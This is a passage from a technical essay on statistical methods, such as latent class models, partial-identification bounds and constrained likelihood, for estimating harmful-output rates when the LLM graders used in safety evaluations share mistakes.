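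Shared false alarms distort the estimates more when harm is rare. With a true rate of 2% and the same shared false alarms, the formulas give a rate of 5.4%. They also give a sensitivity of 0.24 for the third grader, whose true sensitivity is 0.62.

### Different models, same fit

With three graders, a good fit is no evidence of independence. In that example, models that assume different amounts of shared false alarms all reproduce the labels exactly:

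| Assumed ε between graders 1 and 2 | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4% |
| 0.009 | 4.0% |
| 0.014 | 3.0% |
| 0.020 | 2.0% |
| 0.024 | 1.2% |

*A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that this is a general problem. Statisticians had responded to criticism of the independence assumption by adding terms for dependence, which can be done in several ways. Albert and Dodd found that choosing the wrong one can bias estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which choice is wrong.

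Adding graders helps only slowly. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for evaluating schistosomiasis tests, cites findings that two common forms of dependence are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten or fewer tests. Wan and colleagues' eight graders would fall within that range.

Conditional independence is sometimes a reasonable assumption. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* compared ways of reading a gene variant and found no convincing evidence that their errors were correlated. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) points out, however, that language models share training texts, benchmarks, synthetic data and alignment procedures, so their errors may depend on each other in any way.

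### Evidence that graders share mistakes

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer also publish data that allow a direct check of whether graders' mistakes are independent. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 labelled 1,000 items as toxic or not, and experts had judged 65.0% of the items toxic. If the models' mistakes had been independent, all three would have missed the same 4.5% of the toxic items, but they missed the same 14.2%. All three would have flagged the same 0.3% of the non-toxic items, but they flagged the same 4.3%.

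Agreement among the three models was therefore a poor guide to correctness. About 27% of the items that all three passed were toxic, and about 8% of the items that all three flagged were not.

The published shares of the eight label patterns are enough to apply the three-grader formulas. They give a toxicity rate of 51.4%, almost 14 points too low and further off than sampling chance would easily explain. They also make every model look better than it was:

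| Grader | Se, expert labels | Se, independence formulas | J, expert labels | J, independence formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Claude-2 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

These are old models, and the task was toxicity rather than compliance with harmful requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the March audit, is closer to current safety evaluations. It held out each of four graders in turn and examined the outputs that the other three all got wrong. Three of the graders had accuracies of 0.54, 0.59 and 0.51 overall but only 0.17, 0.30 and 0.23 on those outputs. Where exactly one of the others was right, the held-out grader's accuracy ranged from 0.34 to 0.45.

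The audit concludes that difficult outputs are difficult for every grader. That is plausible, but graders whose mistakes are independent given the true label could produce the same drop in accuracy. Suppose four graders each catch 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flag 82% of harmless ones. Each is right on 54% of a balanced set. The outputs that three of them get wrong are almost all harmless, so the fourth is right on only about 18% of those. A latent class model can handle high error rates shared by several graders, but not mistakes that are correlated within the harmful or harmless class.

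The audit's results for individual requests point more clearly to shared mistakes. The audit scores agreement from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous verdict, with a three-to-one split scoring 0.19. On several requests the average agreement score was close to 1, yet the graders consistently disagreed with the human labels. This suggests that their errors depend on the request, and majority voting can't correct errors that most graders share.

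Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench, the web-agent data described earlier. It found dependence of 0.41 to 0.70 between graders, even among trajectories with the same outcome and similar length. One pair of graders was built on the same model. In Ameur and colleagues' simulation, the average error of the three-grader method rose from 0.85 to 3.43 percentage points as dependence grew to 0.231. A random human audit of 10% of the trajectories kept the error between 0.62 and 0.96 points. An error of 3.4 points may be tolerable for an agent that succeeds half the time, but it is larger than a harmful-output rate of 2%. If the two dependence measures are on the same scale, the error may be even larger with real graders, since their dependence was higher than in the simulation.

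### Setting a limit on dependence

An analyst who doubts independence can check how much the estimate changes as the assumption is relaxed. Ameur and colleagues let each covariance and the third moment differ by at most Γ from the values that independence implies. They then keep every true rate that is consistent with the data for at least one permitted set of J values. At Γ = 0 the result is the usual estimate, and a larger Γ gives a wider range. Plotting the range against Γ gives a sensitivity curve.

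In one simulated example, the true rate is 52.5%, and the estimate that assumes independence is 50.2%. Setting the limit on dependence to its actual level in the simulation gives a range of 41.3% to 59.7%, and halving that limit gives 45.7% to 54.7%. Both ranges contain the true rate.

If the limit on ε is too tight, the reported range can exclude the true rate. In the earlier table, an analyst who was sure that ε was between 0 and 0.01 would report a true rate between about 3.7% and 5.4%, when it is actually 2%. The graders' labels can't show whether 0.01 is a fair limit. Ameur and colleagues say the limit must come from human calibration, separate experiments or a range fixed in advance. Without one of these, they recommend publishing the whole curve and not claiming any ranking.

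### One grader in several evaluations

Partial identification means reporting every value of θ that fits the data and the stated assumptions. Sometimes it needs only one grader. Suppose the same grader reports 4%, 30% and 60% in three evaluations, its error rates are constant, and J is above zero. The observed rate can't be lower than f or higher than Se, so f is at most 0.04 and Se is at least 0.60. The middle true rate is

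θ = (0.30 − f)/(Se − f).

Ignoring sampling error, the middle true rate is between 27% and 50%. It is lowest when f = 0.04 and Se = 1, which gives 0.26/0.96 = 27%, and highest when f = 0 and Se = 0.60. By the same reasoning, the first true rate is between 0% and 7%, and the third is between 58% and 100%.

The 30% result alone fits any true rate, and adding the two extreme evaluations is what narrows the range. An analyst can therefore learn something by including a model that almost always refuses and one with no safety training, even if neither is of interest, provided the grader has the same error rates on every model's outputs.

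That condition may fail. Suppose each error rate can differ by up to δ between evaluations. In the middle evaluation, f can then be as high as 0.04 + δ and Se as low as 0.60 − δ:

| Largest difference in Se or f (δ) | Range for the middle true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27% to 50% |
| 5 points | 23% to 55% |
| 10 points | 19% to 60% |
| 20 points | 8% to 75% |
| 30 points | 0% to 100% |

The lower limit, which depends on f, is more trustworthy than the upper limit, which depends on Se. Based on Wan and colleagues' labels, OpenAI Moderation's false-positive rate differed by about 5 percentage points between Llama 2 and Llama 3, but the HarmBench classifier's sensitivity differed by 39. With differences of that size, the lower limit would still be 23%, but there would be no useful upper limit.

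### Bounds from a minimum accuracy

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer start with the least favourable case, in which the graders' mistakes can depend on each other in any way. Adding graders then doesn't narrow the range of possible values for the true rate θ. Any value fits the data, because each pattern of labels could be equally common among harmful and harmless outputs. Assuming that graders flag harmful outputs at least as often as harmless ones doesn't help, because they could still flag both equally often. A method whose 95% intervals must be valid in every such case has to report 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

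A minimum accuracy rules this case out. Suppose Se is at least a and Sp is at least b. The grader flags at least aθ of all outputs, so θ can't exceed p/a. It also flags at most all the harmful outputs and a share 1 − b of the harmless ones. Together these give

(p + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ p/a,

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. These bounds hold for each grader separately, so the true rate must lie within all of them, however strongly the mistakes depend on each other.

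In the toxicity data, GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of items. If its sensitivity is at least the measured 0.795 and its specificity at least the measured 0.871, the true share of toxic items is between 49.7% and 70.7%, a range that contains the expert rate of 65.0%. The other two models give wider ranges that do not narrow this one, and neither do the patterns of agreement among the three. Replacing the measured accuracies with their lower confidence limits widens the range to 46.8% to 74.4%. If the data had recorded only how many models flagged each item, and not which ones, the range based on the measured accuracies would have been 34.8% to 73.1%.

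These bounds intentionally don't use GPT-4's exact error rates. An analyst who trusted those rates could solve p = Jθ + f for θ and get 65.0%. The lower limit allows for perfect sensitivity and the upper limit for perfect specificity. Assuming only a minimum accuracy is useful when earlier validation studies disagree about the grader's accuracy but all put it above that minimum.

Repeated runs of a single grader can also narrow the range. In a simulation by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, each output was graded five times, outputs got 2.84 flags on average, and the true rate of harmful outputs was 65%. If the grader's average accuracy is at least 0.70 in each class, the average number of flags alone gives a range of 38% to 81%, while the full distribution of flag counts gives 48% to 78%. The upper limit falls because harmful outputs must average at least 3.5 flags each, and too few outputs have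 enough flags for more than 78% to meet that average.

### When the reference also makes mistakes

Teams sometimes validate a cheap grader against labels from a stronger language model. Mistakes the two share can make the cheap grader look better than it is. Suppose the first grader in the three-grader example serves as the reference for the second, whose true sensitivity is 80%. At a true rate of 20%, the second grader's apparent sensitivity is 67% if the two graders' mistakes are independent and 95% if they coincide as often as possible.

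In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, Obradović (2022) derives the narrowest possible bounds for this situation when the reference's error rates are known, exactly or within a range. He applies them to BinaxNOW, a rapid Covid-19 test that researchers had compared with PCR. BinaxNOW missed 15.4% of PCR-positive people in the final results of the manufacturer's study, though an interim figure of 8.3% was widely quoted.

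Suppose PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive. The rapid test then caught 84.6% of the infections PCR detected, or 76.1% of all infections. If it caught none of the infections that PCR missed, its true miss rate was 23.9%. It may have caught some of them, but no more than the number of PCR-negative people it flagged, so its true miss rate was at least 20%, which is higher than both published figures.

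Obradović also formalises a weaker alternative to independence, a "tendency to wrongly agree", which means that when the reference is wrong, the new test is more likely than not to make the same mistake. This may suit a grader and a reference from the same model family. In data from a separate study of BinaxNOW, plausible assumptions of this kind gave ranges as narrow as 0.7 points for sensitivity and 0.3 points for specificity, but these ranges depend on the assumed accuracy of PCR.

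### Constrained likelihood

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses limits on error rates to improve a point estimate instead of reporting a range. The method combines a small random sample with both human and grader labels and a much larger set with only grader labels. It chooses the values of θ, Se and f that make all the counts most probable, while keeping Se and f within set intervals.

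The intervals are calculated from the human-labelled sample. If the grader caught four of five harmful outputs, the default 75% interval for Se would run from 0.52 to 0.89, and more labels would narrow it. Restricting the estimate to these intervals stops it from drifting to implausible error rates when labels are scarce, but biases it if the true values lie outside them. At least one of the two 75% intervals would exclude its true value in roughly 44% of evaluations.

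The researchers accept this bias in exchange for lower variance. In their experiments, mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with other methods that don't divide the outputs into groups. When they grouped outputs by the grader's confidence and made a separate estimate for each group, the error was up to about 30% lower than with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

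Without any human labels, the method would be misleading. An analyst could still assume intervals for Se and f, but the counts would again determine only p. The software would return just one of the values of θ that fit, whereas an honest result would give the full range of those values.

### Pooling ranges and ranking models

How to combine ranges depends on whether the evaluations have the same true rate. In the running example, the HarmBench classifier flagged 28.4% of outputs and Llama Guard 3 flagged 47.9%. If each error rate can lie anywhere in its 95% interval from Wan and colleagues' data, the true rate is between 40% and 67% in the first evaluation and between 47% and 57% in the second.

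If both evaluations have the same true rate, it must lie where their ranges overlap, from 47% to 57%. If the ranges did not overlap, at least one assumption would be wrong, or sampling error would have moved a limit. If the true rates may differ, the analyst averages the lower limits, then averages the upper limits with the same weights. Equal weights give a range of 44% to 62%. The weights need to fit the question, for example by matching each model's share of use, because inverse-variance weights have no meaning for a range of possible biases. Adding evaluations reduces the sampling error but not the average width of the ranges.

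Models can sometimes be ranked even when the ranges for their harmful-output rates are wide. When evaluations use different graders, one model is certainly more harmful than another if the lower limit of its range is above the upper limit of the other's. Ameur and colleagues use this comparison to find the set of possible ranks for each model. For example, if three models' harmful-output rates are between 1% and 3%, 2% and 6%, and 8% and 15%, the third is certainly the worst, but either of the others could be the safest.

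Ranking models by the midpoints of their ranges can give the wrong order, because a model's true value may not be near the middle of its range. Ameur and colleagues simulated ranges whose centres were off by 2.5 points in alternating directions. In all 1,000 runs, the sets of possible ranks contained every model's true rank, but ranking by midpoint never recovered the full order.

If the same grader scores both models with constant error rates and J above zero, the observed rates put the models in the right order, so the analyst doesn't need non-overlapping ranges to rank them. If the error rates can differ by up to δ between the models, an observed gap larger than δ still shows which model is more harmful, apart from sampling error. This is because if model B is no more harmful than model A, B's observed rate can exceed A's by at most δ, even when the grader is δ more likely to flag B's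 outputs. OpenAI Moderation's 4.2-point gap between Llama 2 and Llama 3 is too small to rank them this way, because its sensitivity differed by almost 9 points between them.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

A narrower estimate is better only if there is evidence for the assumption that narrows it. For the toxicity items, the three-grader formulas gave a single figure, 51.4%, that was almost 14 points off. They could give a single figure only because they assumed independent mistakes, and the expert labels show that the mistakes were not independent. Without that assumption, the range is 50% to 71%, which may seem useless to someone choosing between two models. Someone who needs a number will probably take the midpoint anyway, or go back to the raw rate.

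Whether a range is too wide also depends on the decision. Suppose a grader flags 2% of a model's outputs and catches at least half of all harmful ones. Ignoring sampling error, the true rate is then at most 4%. This shows that the model meets a 5% limit, but not that it is safer than a model with a true rate of 3%. Such upper limits are most informative when the observed rate is low, as it is for many recent models.

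A better criticism is that bounds also rest on assumptions that need defending. Assuming a sensitivity of at least 0.5 would have been safe for the HarmBench classifier in Gao's data, where its sensitivity was 0.97, but not on Wan and colleagues' Llama 3 outputs, where it was 0.38. A developer could also choose a high minimum to get a low upper limit. However, a reader who rejects the minimum can replace it and recalculate the range in one line, whereas the independence assumption has no equivalent number to change.

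If the range is too wide for the decision, people can label some outputs to narrow it. *Latent Class Analysis* suggests something similar for medical tests, a "partial gold standard" in which only some patients get the definitive test. If people check outputs chosen at random, the result no longer depends on how the graders' mistakes are related.
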